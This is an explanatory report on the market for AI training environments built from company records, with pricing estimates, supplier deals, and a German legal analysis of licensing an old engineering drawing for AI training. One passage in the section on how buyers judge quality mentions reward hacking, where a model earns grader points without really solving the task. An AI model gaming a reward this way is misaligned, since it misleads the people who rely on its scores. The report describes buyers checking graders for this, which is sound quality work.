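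The lab also has to pay for computing, which Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, estimates at about $2,400 per task during training. On that estimate, a $200 task costs the lab $2,600 in all and a $2,000 task costs $4,400, so a tenfold difference in price becomes a 1.7-fold difference in total cost. If all the $2,000 tasks are sound, the $200 tasks are the better buy only if more than 59% of them are sound.

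This calculation suits companies that sell expensive tasks, such as Mechanize, which plans a small number of high-fidelity environments, according to the technology news site Dataconomy. A lab can also test a batch cheaply and discard the bad tasks before spending the full $2,400 on each. Still, a lab has good reason to care more about quality than about a price difference of a few hundred dollars.

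Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a lab pays roughly four to five times as much for exclusive tasks, which the supplier may not sell to anyone else. If five labs would each pay $1,000 for a task, the supplier earns $5,000 by selling it to all of them, about the same as from one exclusive sale. A supplier that expects only two or three buyers would therefore earn more from an exclusive deal, if a lab offers one.

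Exclusivity is harder to promise when tasks are based on an archive. The supplier can refuse to sell its tasks to a second lab, but if the manufacturer can still license its drawings to others, a competitor could use them to write nearly identical tasks. A lab that pays the higher price may therefore insist that the supplier also has exclusive rights to the drawings. The manufacturer would then lose its other potential buyers and should ask for more money.

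### How buyers judge quality

The people Barber and Denain interviewed cared most about whether a high score meant the model had really solved the task. Earning points without doing the work is called reward hacking. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader for reward hacking, so a good part of the price pays for testing.

On difficulty, several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2.5% success rate, 64 attempts have about an 80% chance of including at least one success for the model to learn from. If a model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so the supplier needs someone who can solve it without having seen the answer. One interviewee suggested that a lab might drop a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time.

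Labs also want tasks of varying difficulty, because a task that is too hard at first can become useful after the model has had some training. One researcher preferred tasks that draw on common skills to unrelated ones. A single manufacturer's archive could provide both. Its simplest drawings might show bushings and its hardest complete gearboxes, and a model that can choose the fit for a bushing has learned something it needs for the gearbox.

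Some buyers have become stricter in 2026. 虎嗅 reports that Chinese labs have begun to calculate the return on their purchases. One method is to train a model with and without a batch of data and compare the results. Labs have blacklisted suppliers after finding their data disorganized. Faults are common even in well-known collections. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair software, and a check of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4%.

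A supplier can run a small version of the same test before approaching a lab. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) reports that Ooak, a Paris start-up that licenses company records, has recently begun to train small models on its material to see whether their scores rise. Ooak does this partly because labs disclose little about what they want. A request for one kind of data could show a competitor where a lab is trying to improve.

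A company with an engineering archive could use this test to find out cheaply whether training on old drawings improves a model at all. If even a small model doesn't improve, the company has little reason to convert the rest of the archive.

### What labs spend

Suppliers and lab staff told Barber and Denain that they expected demand to grow. Contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and one researcher had seen contracts for $300,000 to $500,000. One founder predicted that office workflows would "explode" in 2026. Others wanted longer tasks in which a model has to use several programs. Demand for mathematics tasks seemed to be declining, because they are easy to make and models learn less from them that helps with other work.

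They did not describe mechanical design as a growth area. OpenAI's 3 November post on engineering shows that at least one lab has since become interested in engineering, but that interest may not lead it to buy drawings.

The largest sum publicly discussed comes from a September 2025 report by the technology news site The Information, which said Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The amount Anthropic went on to spend does not appear to be public.

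Outside estimates of lab spending vary widely. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, a January 2026 analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year and projected three- to fivefold growth. Fivefold growth from $50 million, for example, would bring it to only $250 million. *The data industry is still immature*, personal notes from May by tomwong001, repeats reports that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI spend hundreds of millions a year. Neither source is strong evidence, and their figures may not cover the same things.

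Anthropic could afford $1 billion. It spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A billion dollars a year is $500 million per half-year, less than 6% of that.

Suppliers' revenue is better evidence of what labs pay. Mercor, which supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of general AI models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) relays these figures from a financial document that The Information obtained. These developers therefore paid Mercor about $560 million in six months. But Mercor's main business is finding experts who judge and correct models' answers, so the amount paid for training tasks alone must be smaller.

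Chinese labs buy from American suppliers too. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Again, there is no separate figure for environments. A German machine builder with Chinese competitors may not want its drawings to reach a Chinese lab, and would then need a contract that rules this out.

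### micro1's billion-dollar programme

On 9 October 2026 micro1 announced that it would spend $1 billion over twelve months on buying and licensing company records. Constantin reports that the bank Citi and Hercules Capital, which lends to young companies, are providing the money. micro1 removes identifying details, then uses the records to build environments in which models practise office work. Its stated reason is that real businesses involve "incomplete information, competing priorities and exceptions that require judgment".

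The plan is large for micro1. *micro1*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates that the company's annualised revenue reached $1 billion in October, up from $500 million in August. Much of that probably goes to the experts it hires. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to such contractors, and if micro1 does the same, a year at October's rate would leave it roughly $330 million before other costs, which is not enough to pay for the programme.

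It would also have to make many deals or very large ones. In a September court filing, micro1 said it had made more than 50 purchases in 45 days, according to Shao. At that rate it would make about 400 a year and have to pay an average of $2.5 million for each to spend the whole sum. micro1 did not name the sellers or disclose the prices, so it isn't clear whether it has ever paid that much.

When Constantin reported on the programme, micro1 was advertising three levels of payment, starting at $100,000, $500,000 and $1 million. Its web page for sellers, *Monetize your company's operational data*, now lists a top level starting at $3 million. The bottom level, $100,000 to $500,000, is more relevant to most manufacturers, since the top one is for "highly unique" data with significant value for developing the most advanced models.

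The page also sets out the conditions:

| Subject | micro1's terms | What they would mean for a German archive |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At least 30 full-time employees and substantial historical records | Most small workshops would not qualify, but firms with big archives usually would |
| Country | Priority for American companies, then other Western ones | A German firm could apply but would not be a first choice |
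| Language | Records mainly in English, and staff who can deal with micro1 in English | Most old German archives would not qualify |
| Consent | The two sides agree licence terms, and the company can review samples before use | The owner could check a sample but would not see every sheet |
| Anonymising | micro1 removes personal information "when relevant" and may rewrite some records | Names would go, but dimensions and tolerances could stay |
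| Resale | None until micro1 has anonymised personal information, then only to buyers in the United States and allied countries | Several labs could receive the material |
| Deletion | micro1 deletes raw data on an agreed schedule | A model would keep what it had already learned |

micro1's language condition helps The General Data Company most. The company's founders look for records in German, which micro1, the best-funded buyer of company records in this market, mostly doesn't want for now. But micro1 could drop the condition at any time, and its page already allows for companies from other regions when customers want them.

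The promise to anonymise is less useful to a manufacturer than to an office. The sensitive details in emails are often people's names, but in drawings they are more likely to be dimensions that took years of trials to get right, and removing the draughtsman's name doesn't hide those. Rewriting doesn't suit drawings very well either. A program can change the customer and the date in an email without spoiling the task, but if it changes "26 r6" to another size or fit, the sleeve may no longer hold in its housing.

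In *Enterprise Data Partnership*, another page for possible sellers, micro1 says it does not aim to copy anyone's products or competitive advantages. That describes micro1's own intentions, but once a lab has trained a model on the material, the manufacturer's competitors can use the model too. A sensible contract would address that risk directly.

A seller also has to hand over its records before it knows whether it will be paid. micro1 has up to 30 days to review the delivery, then asks for an invoice and pays within another 30 days. A manufacturer could reduce the risk by sending a small batch first, or by agreeing in advance what happens to the files if micro1 rejects them.

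### Other purchases of company records

Ooak, a European start-up, is the closest comparison to The General Data Company. It licenses records from companies, mostly with 50 to 500 employees, and turns the records into environments, which it sells to American labs. Shao reports that Ooak pays $50,000 to $1 million per deal, and more for especially rare data. About 70 organisations have signed, including law firms and research laboratories.

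Ooak says it now earns more than $100 million a year, which it calculated by multiplying its average monthly revenue over the past two months by 12. Revenue may not stay at that level, and Ooak doesn't name its customers either. But it has disclosed its payments, investors and number of suppliers, so its claims are easier to assess than those of The General Data Company.

Ooak began with an unplanned sale. Around the start of 2024, its founder, Pierre-Louis Vouteau, offered OpenAI a British education company's technology for building an AI tutor. OpenAI was more interested in the company's mathematics problems, which came with answers that researchers could use to check a model's work, and eventually bought them. Vouteau then looked for other records that show how work turned out. For example, an order for stock is more useful with a record of whether the goods reached the warehouse. The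 equivalent in an engineering archive is a drawing with the inspection report for the parts made from it.

Ooak gives owners somewhat more control than micro1 promises. The owner chooses which records Ooak may see, can inspect a sample after Ooak has removed personal details, and must approve the release before anything goes to a lab. Ooak also replaces each person's name with a single substitute throughout the records, so a reader can still follow a decision from an email to a project file. Part numbers in an engineering archive would need the same treatment, because a change note is useless if nobody can match it to its drawing.

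The best-documented sale is that of Spirit Airlines' records. Mercor bid $7.5 million, Google $10 million and micro1 $12.5 million. According to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026), a federal bankruptcy judge in New York approved the sale to Google on 17 November, although micro1 had bid more. The court's privacy reviewer had said more time was needed to investigate micro1, and Google had since agreed to several safeguards.

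Google needed those safeguards because the flight attendants' union had sued and 121 members of Congress had criticised the deal. The company agreed to leave out medical, disciplinary and safety records, among others, and not to try to identify anyone. An independent assessor chosen jointly with the union will review the data. A family manufacturer would face fewer objections than an airline with thousands of former employees, but its shift books and complaint letters would also contain names.

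Spirit's archive has about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, so Google is paying less than two cents per message. A $2,000 task costs more than 100,000 times as much as one message because someone has already chosen the records, written a question and built a grader. A manufacturer that sells its archive unprocessed should expect a bulk price more like Spirit's.

Turing, another data supplier, has bought the code of five to ten failed start-ups. Shao reports that Turing's chief executive put the average price in the tens of thousands of dollars. That is well below micro1's minimum payment of $100,000. The price of code may be a better guide than the price of emails to the value of a CAD archive, since code and CAD archives both consist of technical designs and sometimes include the history of changes. But a failed start-up has few other uses for its code and often no engineers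 left to explain it, whereas a working manufacturer can refuse a low offer and answer a task writer's questions.

Shao concludes that there is no reliable average market price for a failed company's data. The public figures mix completed purchases with unsuccessful bids and advertised rates, and the sellers offered very different things.

### What an archive of 1,000 tasks might earn

The following calculation is an illustration. It does not describe The General Data Company, whose prices and licence terms are undisclosed.

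If an archive yields 1,000 tasks good enough for a lab to accept, and each sells for $200 to $2,000 without exclusivity, one lab would pay $200,000 to $2 million for the set. If exclusive rights cost 4.5 times as much, the middle of the founders' range, the lab would pay $900,000 to $9 million. Barber and Denain do not specify whether the $200 to $2,000 price includes exclusivity, so this estimate assumes it does not.

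The costs need more guesswork:

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | One payment to the manufacturer, at the bottom of micro1's advertised range | $100,000 |
| Conversion | 1,000 sheets at $50 each for scanning, extracting data and removing names | $50,000 |
| Engineers' time | Four hours for each of the 1,000 accepted tasks, at $100 an hour | $400,000 |
| Rejected tasks | 250 more drafts that take four hours each and then fail the checks | $100,000 |
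| **Total** | | **$650,000** |

If half the sheets are usable, the engineers need 2.5 drafts from each, fewer than the 3.5 questions per sheet in LED-BENCH. The $100 hourly rate is also an assumption. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for lawyers and $170 for specialists in condensed-matter physics to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). An engineer who can read old German drawings and write a grader might well cost more than $100 an hour.

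| Sale to one lab | Revenue | Left after costs of $650,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 a task, not exclusive | $200,000 | −$450,000 |
| $900 a task, exclusive | $900,000 | $250,000 |
| $2,000 a task, not exclusive | $2,000,000 | $1,350,000 |
| $9,000 a task, exclusive | $9,000,000 | $8,350,000 |

Under these assumptions, a supplier that sells the set once must charge at least $650 a task to break even. A supplier that sells it to several labs can charge each one less, since an extra copy costs almost nothing to deliver. If four labs each paid $200 a task, the supplier would take in $800,000 and make a profit of $150,000.

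The most doubtful assumption is that every task takes four hours whatever its price. A lab that pays $2,000 per task probably expects a harder task with a better grader. If such a task takes 20 hours, the engineers' time for all 1,250 drafts costs $2.5 million and the total cost is $2.65 million, so a single non-exclusive sale at $2,000 per task loses $650,000. If a cheaper task takes only one hour per draft, the total cost falls to $275,000, but a single non-exclusive sale at $200 per task still loses $75,000. In both cases, the supplier needs either several buyers or an exclusive deal, unless AI models can do much of the engineers' work.

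The rejection rate matters almost as much. If half the drafts fail instead of a fifth, the engineers have to write 2,000 to get 1,000 good ones. At four hours per draft, that adds $300,000 to the bill. The calculation leaves out the founders' salaries, legal advice, the search for manufacturers and the computing needed to test how hard each task is.

The assumed $100,000 payment to the manufacturer would be half of the supplier's revenue at the lowest task price but only about 1% at the highest. A 10% share of revenue would instead pay the manufacturer between $20,000 and $900,000. The share would pay more than the fixed fee if the tasks sold for over $1 million in total, but the manufacturer would need the right to inspect the supplier's accounts.

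### Will labs build the tasks themselves?

All of this depends on labs continuing to buy. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently, and both Anthropic and xAI have advertised jobs building environments. A lab that does the work itself keeps its training priorities confidential and avoids paying a supplier's margin. In some fields, such as AI research, it also has better experts than any supplier.

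Other accounts agree that labs both build and buy environments. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta build their own, but that the scale and complexity of the work have created demand for specialists. tomwong001 writes that Chinese labs usually find it better to build their own because the data on sale is poor. According to Sacra's *Labs Internalize Data Operations*, labs take over the easiest work first, and suppliers remain strongest where they have scarce experts or unusually hard workflows.

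Reading a dimension from a clean drawing is easy by that standard, while tasks built on scrap reports and change notes would be harder for a lab to replace.

Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, 茄子 reports, so a lab that hired the same experts directly at the same rates would save at most about a third of its bill. The lab would then have to recruit and manage them, and Barber and Denain's interviewees considered managing experts and checking their work harder than finding them. Mercor forecasts that the labs' share of its revenue will fall from about 91% to less than a third by 2030, as it sells more to other businesses.

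So far the move in-house has not stopped suppliers from growing. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier, and Sacra's estimate for micro1 doubled between August and October. These figures show strong demand this year, but not how long it will last. Shao reports talk of a bubble among data brokers and says demand could fall if models can carry a skill over to similar jobs, because labs would then need fewer examples. The BenchCAD experiment with ten unfamiliar families of parts suggests that this transfer is still weak for shapes, at least in a small model.

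Suppliers can reply that a lab may copy their method but not an archive it has no right to use. This is a better defence than skill at writing graders, which a lab can acquire by hiring a few people. But a lab can also buy the right directly, as Google did with Spirit's records. Google went through months of objections to get an archive of some 600 million messages, and it might not do the same for a single nail maker's records. A supplier that had already licensed, checked and converted fifty small archives would save a lab from having to negotiate with each company in German.

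The lab may not need that particular archive either. If two gearbox makers have similar records and one refuses to sell, a lab or a competing supplier can ask the other. The argument is strongest for records that are hard to find elsewhere, such as decades of test results on an unusual product.

Vouteau defends the business differently. He argues that much of Ooak's work comes after a company has signed, when Ooak has to extract the records, remove personal details and piece together files from several programs. That may explain why a lab would rather pay someone else today, but a lab could learn to do this work itself, perhaps with its own models.

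If the rights to the drawings are what a lab cannot copy, the manufacturer is in a stronger position than the start-up. The start-up has only the rights its contract grants, and when a non-exclusive licence runs out, the manufacturer can offer the same drawings directly to a lab. An exclusive licence would protect the start-up for longer. Neither kind of licence helps if some of the drawings belong to the manufacturer's customers, who may have to agree before anyone can license those drawings.

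## Who may license a German engineering drawing

A manufacturer may have a drawing on file without having the right to license it. The draughtsman may still hold the copyright, a customer may have forbidden the firm to show the drawing to anyone, and the firm needs a permit to send some technical files abroad. A hypothetical drawing of a car bracket raises most of these problems.

In March 1985 a car-parts supplier needs a drawing of a fuel-pump bracket. The carmaker's specification gives the positions of the bolt holes, the load the bracket must bear and the corrosion test it must pass. The supplier's own draughtsmen are busy, so it pays a freelancer, Krämer, 600 marks to make the drawing. The one-line order doesn't mention rights.

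Krämer draws a bracket made from a strip of 3 mm steel, with two bends and two 9 mm holes 80 mm apart. The title block contains Krämer's name, the initials of the engineer who checked the sheet and the carmaker's part number. A notice along the edge forbids anyone to copy the sheet, pass it on or disclose its contents without express permission. Such notices were common, and their wording came from a German standard, DIN 34. The parts supplier made the bracket until 1996 and kept the drawing. A data supplier now offers to license the whole archive for AI training.

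### Copyright in the drawing

Section 2(1) no. 7 of the German Copyright Act protects "illustrations of a scientific or technical nature", including drawings and plans, in the wording of the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Act on Copyright and Related Rights* (1965), the official English translation. The protection covers the way Krämer depicted the bracket. It does not cover the bracket, so anyone may make one to Krämer's dimensions or draw it again in different views. (A patent could have protected the bracket itself, but patents last at most twenty years.)

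This affects which training tasks need permission. If an engineer takes the dimensions from the sheet and builds a new CAD model, the finished task may contain nothing Krämer could claim. A task on reading old drawings, however, has to include the sheet itself or a large part of it.

Section 2(2) protects only the author's "own intellectual creations", so a purely routine drawing has no copyright. Krämer could choose which views to show and how to arrange the dimensions, but drawing standards fix much of this, and a bent strip with two holes leaves little to decide. In a 2020 case about the Brompton folding bicycle, the EU's Court of Justice held that an object is not original if technical constraints left its maker no creative freedom. By that standard, anyone may be free to copy Krämer's sheet.

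A seller should not rely on this. Germany's Federal Court of Justice set a modest threshold for protecting technical drawings in a 1991 case about exploded views, which show a product's parts separated. It added that a drawing with little originality gets narrow protection. That helps someone who redraws the part but not someone who scans the sheet, because a scan copies everything. A large archive will also contain elaborate assembly drawings, which have a much better claim to protection than the drawing of the bracket.

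Copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, counted from the end of that year. If Krämer died in 2015, the rights last until the end of 2085. If a drawing is unpublished and its author is unknown, section 66 sets the limit at 70 years after its creation, which is the end of 2055 for a sheet from 1985. Even an old drawing may therefore still be protected. If a draughtsman signed a sheet in 1936 and died in 1970, the rights last until the end of 2040.

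Employees probably made most of the drawings in a typical archive. Under section 43, the ordinary rules on authors' contracts apply to employees too, unless the terms or nature of the job lead to a different result. German courts usually infer that an employee has granted the employer the rights its business needs. A machine builder can therefore change an employee's drawing or send it to a subcontractor without asking the employee. It is less clear that the builder's business needs the right to license drawings for AI training.

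The rule for computer programs is simpler. Section 69b gives the employer alone all economic rights in a program that an employee writes as part of the job. This rule may cover a script that builds a part, but it does not cover a drawing.

### What the supplier got for 600 marks

Krämer was not an employee, so the supplier has only the rights that Krämer granted. Under section 29, a living author cannot transfer the copyright but can grant others the right to use the work. Possession of the original sheet doesn't prove such a grant. Under section 44, an author who sells an original does not, in cases of doubt, grant the buyer any right of use.

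Because the order does not list any permitted uses, Section 31(5) limits the supplier's rights to the purpose both sides had in mind, which in 1985 was to get the carmaker's approval, make the bracket and supply spare parts. The supplier can probably scan the sheet for its own workshop. But neither side intended the supplier to sell copies to AI labs, so the order almost certainly does not give it that right.

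Broader wording would not automatically have solved the problem, because nobody in 1985 would have thought of AI training as a way to use a drawing. Until the end of 2007, German law made any grant of rights for unknown types of use void. Since 2008, section 31a has allowed such grants in writing, and the author can revoke them until three months after the other side sends notice of the new use. A transitional rule, section 137l, covers contracts from 1966 to 2007:

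1. The author must have granted all essential rights exclusively, without limits of place or time.
2. If so, the law treats types of use that were unknown at the time as part of the grant, unless the author objects.
3. If people already knew of the type of use on 1 January 2008, the author had one year to object. Otherwise, the right to object ends three months after the firm sends a notice to the author's last known address.
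4. When the new use begins, the author can claim separate fair payment, but only through a collecting society, an organisation that manages rights for many authors.

Krämer's order probably fails at the first step because it does not grant exclusive or worldwide rights. A supplier whose contract covered "all rights, worldwide and permanently" would be in a much better position and could send the notice.

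It is unclear which deadline in the third step would apply. Researchers were training models on data long before 2008, but there was no market for drawings as training data, and German courts usually treat a type of use as known only once it is economically important. A careful firm would send the notice anyway.

A firm that holds the right to use a drawing for AI training may still need the author's consent to pass that right on. Sections 34 and 35 generally require consent before a holder transfers a right of use or grants further rights under it, although the author may not refuse in bad faith. The firm needs no consent if it is sold as a whole and the rights go with it.

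Section 32a also gives authors a claim to more money if their fee proves disproportionately low compared with what others earn from the work. The author can claim directly from a company further down the licensing chain, and no contract can waive this claim in advance. Krämer's 600 marks are about €307, and a lab might pay several times that for a single task. But most of that price would be for the question and the grader, so a claim over one bracket would be weak. A freelancer who drew half the archive might have a stronger claim.

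The simplest solution is to offer Krämer a fee for a new written licence that mentions AI training. If Krämer has died, the supplier has to find the heirs.

### The exception for text and data mining

Section 44b of the Copyright Act allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining. The Federal Ministry of Justice translation defines this as the automated analysis of digital or digitised works to gather information, such as patterns and trends. In GEMA v OpenAI, a case about song lyrics, the Munich Regional Court took the exception to cover the copying involved in compiling a training set (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). Those copies were not in dispute, so this point did not decide the case.

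The exception only partly helps someone who sells an archive. It allows copying but does not give a data supplier a general right to pass copies on. Whoever makes the copies must delete them once they are no longer needed for the analysis, whereas a supplier would want to keep a task and sell it again. No court appears to have decided whether running a training task on a drawing counts as analysis under the exception.

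Krämer can also opt out. A reservation of rights has to be machine-readable only if the work is available online, so a letter should be enough for a sheet in a cabinet. The printed notice might count as a reservation too, though the supplier put it there to protect its own interests.

Section 44b does not override the carmaker's trade secret protection or contracts either. The EU directive behind it invalidates contract terms that restrict data mining by research organisations, but not those that restrict commercial data mining. A lab that collects public web pages therefore benefits more from the exception than a manufacturer with an unpublished archive.

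### Trade secrets and the carmaker's confidentiality clause

Even if Krämer agrees, the carmaker may object. Section 2 of Germany's Trade Secrets Act of 2019 sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must have economic value because people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot easily get it. Its lawful holder must protect it with measures reasonable in the circumstances. The holder must also have a legitimate interest in keeping it secret.

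The bracket's shape fails the first condition because section 3 of the Act allows anyone who has bought such a car to remove the bracket and measure it. But measuring one bracket does not reveal the tolerance on the hole spacing or the load in the carmaker's specification. These could still be secret after forty years, provided they still have value, as they might if the carmaker uses the same load figures for its current models.

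To judge the second condition, a court would look at how the firms treated the sheet. The printed notice helps, and so does a locked archive with a list of who may enter. If any visiting tradesman could walk past open cabinets, the sheet may already have lost its protection.

Disclosing a secret to a data supplier does not end its protection if the data supplier has promised to keep it confidential. Manufacturers share secrets with subcontractors on the same terms. The risk of losing protection grows as more people get access. The data supplier may send the drawing to several labs, whose staff and contractors can open it, and the public may later use a model trained on it. If any user could get the tolerance by asking the model, the information would be easy to obtain and probably no longer secret. The carmaker and the supplier would then both lose their protection.

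Car and aircraft suppliers typically hold customers' drawings under contracts that forbid disclosure to third parties without explicit consent, according to RDP, a computing hardware vendor. RDP uses this to argue for keeping AI systems in-house, so it has an interest in stressing the risk, but such clauses are common. In the example, the carmaker's 1985 purchase conditions require its written consent before the supplier shows anyone "drawings, specifications and information derived from them". Krämer's drawing contains hole positions from the specification, so the clause covers it even though the supplier paid for the drawing.

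The clause could stop the deal in two ways. If the supplier breaks it, the carmaker can claim damages or an agreed penalty under contract law, even if the information is no longer a trade secret. If the information is still a trade secret, section 4 of the Trade Secrets Act also forbids the disclosure, and a buyer who knew or should have known of the breach is liable too. A carmaker's part number in the title block is an obvious reason for a buyer to ask questions, and blacking it out would not remove the supplier's duty to the carmaker.

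Some confidentiality clauses end a few years after the business relationship, while others have no time limit. If the supplier can't find the 1985 conditions, it should ask the carmaker instead of assuming there were none.

The supplier may have its own secrets in the same folder. If its foreman worked out how to bend the strip without cracking it, the press settings and scrap reports may belong to the supplier alone. It could license those records after removing the carmaker's figures.

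### Names in the title block and files sent abroad

Krämer's name and the engineer's initials are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation if the two people are alive and identifiable. The supplier needs a legal ground to share them. To send them to a US company that no EU adequacy decision covers, it also needs an approved safeguard, such as the EU's standard contractual clauses. A model can process the bracket drawing without the names, so the simplest course is to remove them during conversion.

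This has a drawback under copyright law. Section 13 gives authors the right to have their names on their work, and the supplier can't ask Krämer for permission if it no longer knows who made the drawing. The supplier should therefore keep a private register of authors, and Krämer's new licence should allow copies without a name. Letters and shift books need more care than drawings, because they may mention someone's illness or mistakes.

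Export law applies when the file leaves the EU. Regulation (EU) 2021/821 controls dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the technology for them. Emailing a controlled drawing to California is an export, and so is letting someone there open it on a German server.

The regulation's Annex I lists the controlled goods. As a rule, a drawing falls under the controls if it contains information "required" to develop, make or use a listed product. "Required" information is specifically responsible for reaching the performance that put the product on the list. A drawing of a bracket for an ordinary car is very unlikely to qualify. However, a German machine builder's archive may contain drawings of very precise machine tools or of valves for dangerous chemicals. Some of these products are on the list, and a drawing isn't exempt because it is old.

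Even listed drawings may not need an individual licence for export to the United States. A general authorisation, EU001, covers most of them if the exporter meets the registration and reporting conditions, though it excludes some of the most sensitive items. Parts specially designed for military vehicles come under a separate German list. A firm that is unsure can ask BAFA, the federal export office, before sending anything.

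### Whether a trained model can reproduce the drawing

The best German precedent on what a model retains from its training data is GEMA v OpenAI, decided on 11 November 2025. GEMA, the collecting society for music, sued over the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data. GEMA's lawyers turned off web search, asked the chatbot simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?", and received clearly recognisable versions of the lyrics.

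The court concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics, even though the models had no separate file for each song and the text was spread across their parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The court compared this to an MP3 file, which is legally a copy even after compression has discarded part of the recording. Section 44b did not protect OpenAI, because the models had absorbed the complete lyrics instead of just extracting information from them. LG München I ordered OpenAI to stop or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and held it liable for damages.

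OpenAI had argued that users can provoke such output, and showed that a series of thirteen puzzle questions could make the chatbot put together lines from two songs. The court found that example very different from GEMA's simple questions, which contained none of the lyrics beyond the title.

A model is less likely to memorise Krämer's drawing, which is in one archive, than famous lyrics that appear on many websites. The judgment cites research in which repetition in the training data is the suspected main cause of memorisation. A lab may run a reinforcement learning task on the drawing many times, but that training reinforces the model's successful answers, and the drawing is only part of the input. The model might therefore learn that the bracket's holes are 80 mm apart without being able to redraw the sheet. The risk of memorisation would be higher if the lab also used the drawing in pre-training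 or trained the model to copy it.

Copyright does not protect the hole spacing, but trade secret law might protect a tolerance or a load. The training is therefore a greater risk to the carmaker than to Krämer.

It would also be harder to prove that a model had memorised the bracket. The Munich court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex, but 9 mm is an ordinary size for a hole that takes an 8 mm bolt. If an engineer gave a model the load and the bolt spacing, the model could design a similar bracket without having seen Krämer's. As in OpenAI's puzzle, the user would have supplied much of the answer.

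OpenAI has appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). On 31 July 2026, the same Munich chamber ruled in a second GEMA case, against the American music generator Suno, over six songs. The order forbids Suno to copy the songs for training in the United States, to store them in its model or to offer that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. The law firm CMS notes that this judgment is not final either. Because the same chamber decided both cases, the second adds little independent support for the first.

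In the Suno ruling, the court applied American copyright law to the training copies made in the United States and rejected Suno's fair use defence, as SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) explains. According to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, only collecting societies can sue in the Munich court over copying in the United States the way GEMA did, so Krämer would probably have to sue over that copying in America.

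Other courts may disagree with the Munich court. A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, as the model did not store them. The two cases are hard to compare because GEMA had shown that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics.

The EU's highest court may not settle the question soon. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the Court of Justice to leave the two questions about training unanswered. The Court does not have to follow this advice. Szpunar reasoned that there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, and that the publisher's special right covers only "online use" of a press publication, which does not include training. In case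 the Court disagrees, Szpunar also addressed training and took the view that it involves copying.

### Whether a manufacturer can withdraw its licence

When a licence ends, the lab can delete the scans and stop running the tasks, but the training is hard to reverse. To be sure of removing what the model has learned, the lab would have to go back to a version from before the training and repeat all the later work. A lab is unlikely to agree to that for one archive. It could more easily block answers that contain the drawing, but according to the Munich judgment, researchers have not found a complete way to prevent models from reproducing training data.

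If the model can still output Krämer's drawing after the licence ends, the Munich court's reasoning suggests that the model contains a copy and needs a licence. Krämer would have no copyright claim against the model's continued use if it has only become slightly better at designing brackets, because it then contains no copy of the drawing.

The carmaker probably could not use the Trade Secrets Act to have a general AI model recalled or destroyed. The Act lets the holder of a trade secret demand this for products that benefit considerably from the secret's unlawful use, unless it would be disproportionate, but a general AI model benefits very little from the drawing of one bracket.

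### Checks before a sale

Checking the rights to every sheet can cost more than the archive earns. If a data supplier paid $100,000 for 1,000 sheets, each would bring in $100, which pays for twenty minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. A manufacturer therefore has to sort its drawings into groups and leave out those that need individual permission, unless they are especially valuable.

| Check | Where to look | Result for the bracket |
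|---|---|---|
| Who made the drawing? | Title block, staff records, old invoices | A freelancer, so Krämer or the heirs should agree |
| Does it contain a customer's information? | Part number, specification, order file | Yes, the hole positions and the load |
| What did the firm promise the customer? | Purchase conditions, confidentiality agreements | The carmaker must consent in writing |
| Is anything in it still secret and valuable? | Current products, engineers who know the trade | The shape is not, but tolerances and loads may be |
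| Does it name anyone? | Title block, revision record | Two people, whose names should come off the copy |
| Does it need an export licence? | Annex I, the German military list | Almost certainly not |

The bracket drawing should stay out of the sale until Krämer and the carmaker have both agreed in writing. Drawings that employees made for the firm's own products, without a customer's specification, are the easiest to clear.

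### Contract terms for a careful seller

The contract should limit the buyer to making and running training tasks, and name the labs and countries that may receive the files. A licence for "any use in connection with AI" might allow the buyer to publish a drawing as part of a benchmark. The contract should also forbid anyone to make parts from the drawings or try to identify the customers.

Each lab should make its confidentiality promise directly to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer's only contract is with a start-up that later closes, the manufacturer may be unable to enforce the promise against the lab. Disputes could go to arbitration, because American courts enforce foreign arbitration awards under an international treaty, while no such treaty covers German court judgments.

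Before releasing a model, the lab should test whether the model reveals protected material. The lab could ask it for a part by name or number and compare the answers with the drawing. The lab should send the manufacturer the results in writing, and it should have to block any answer that reveals a secret.

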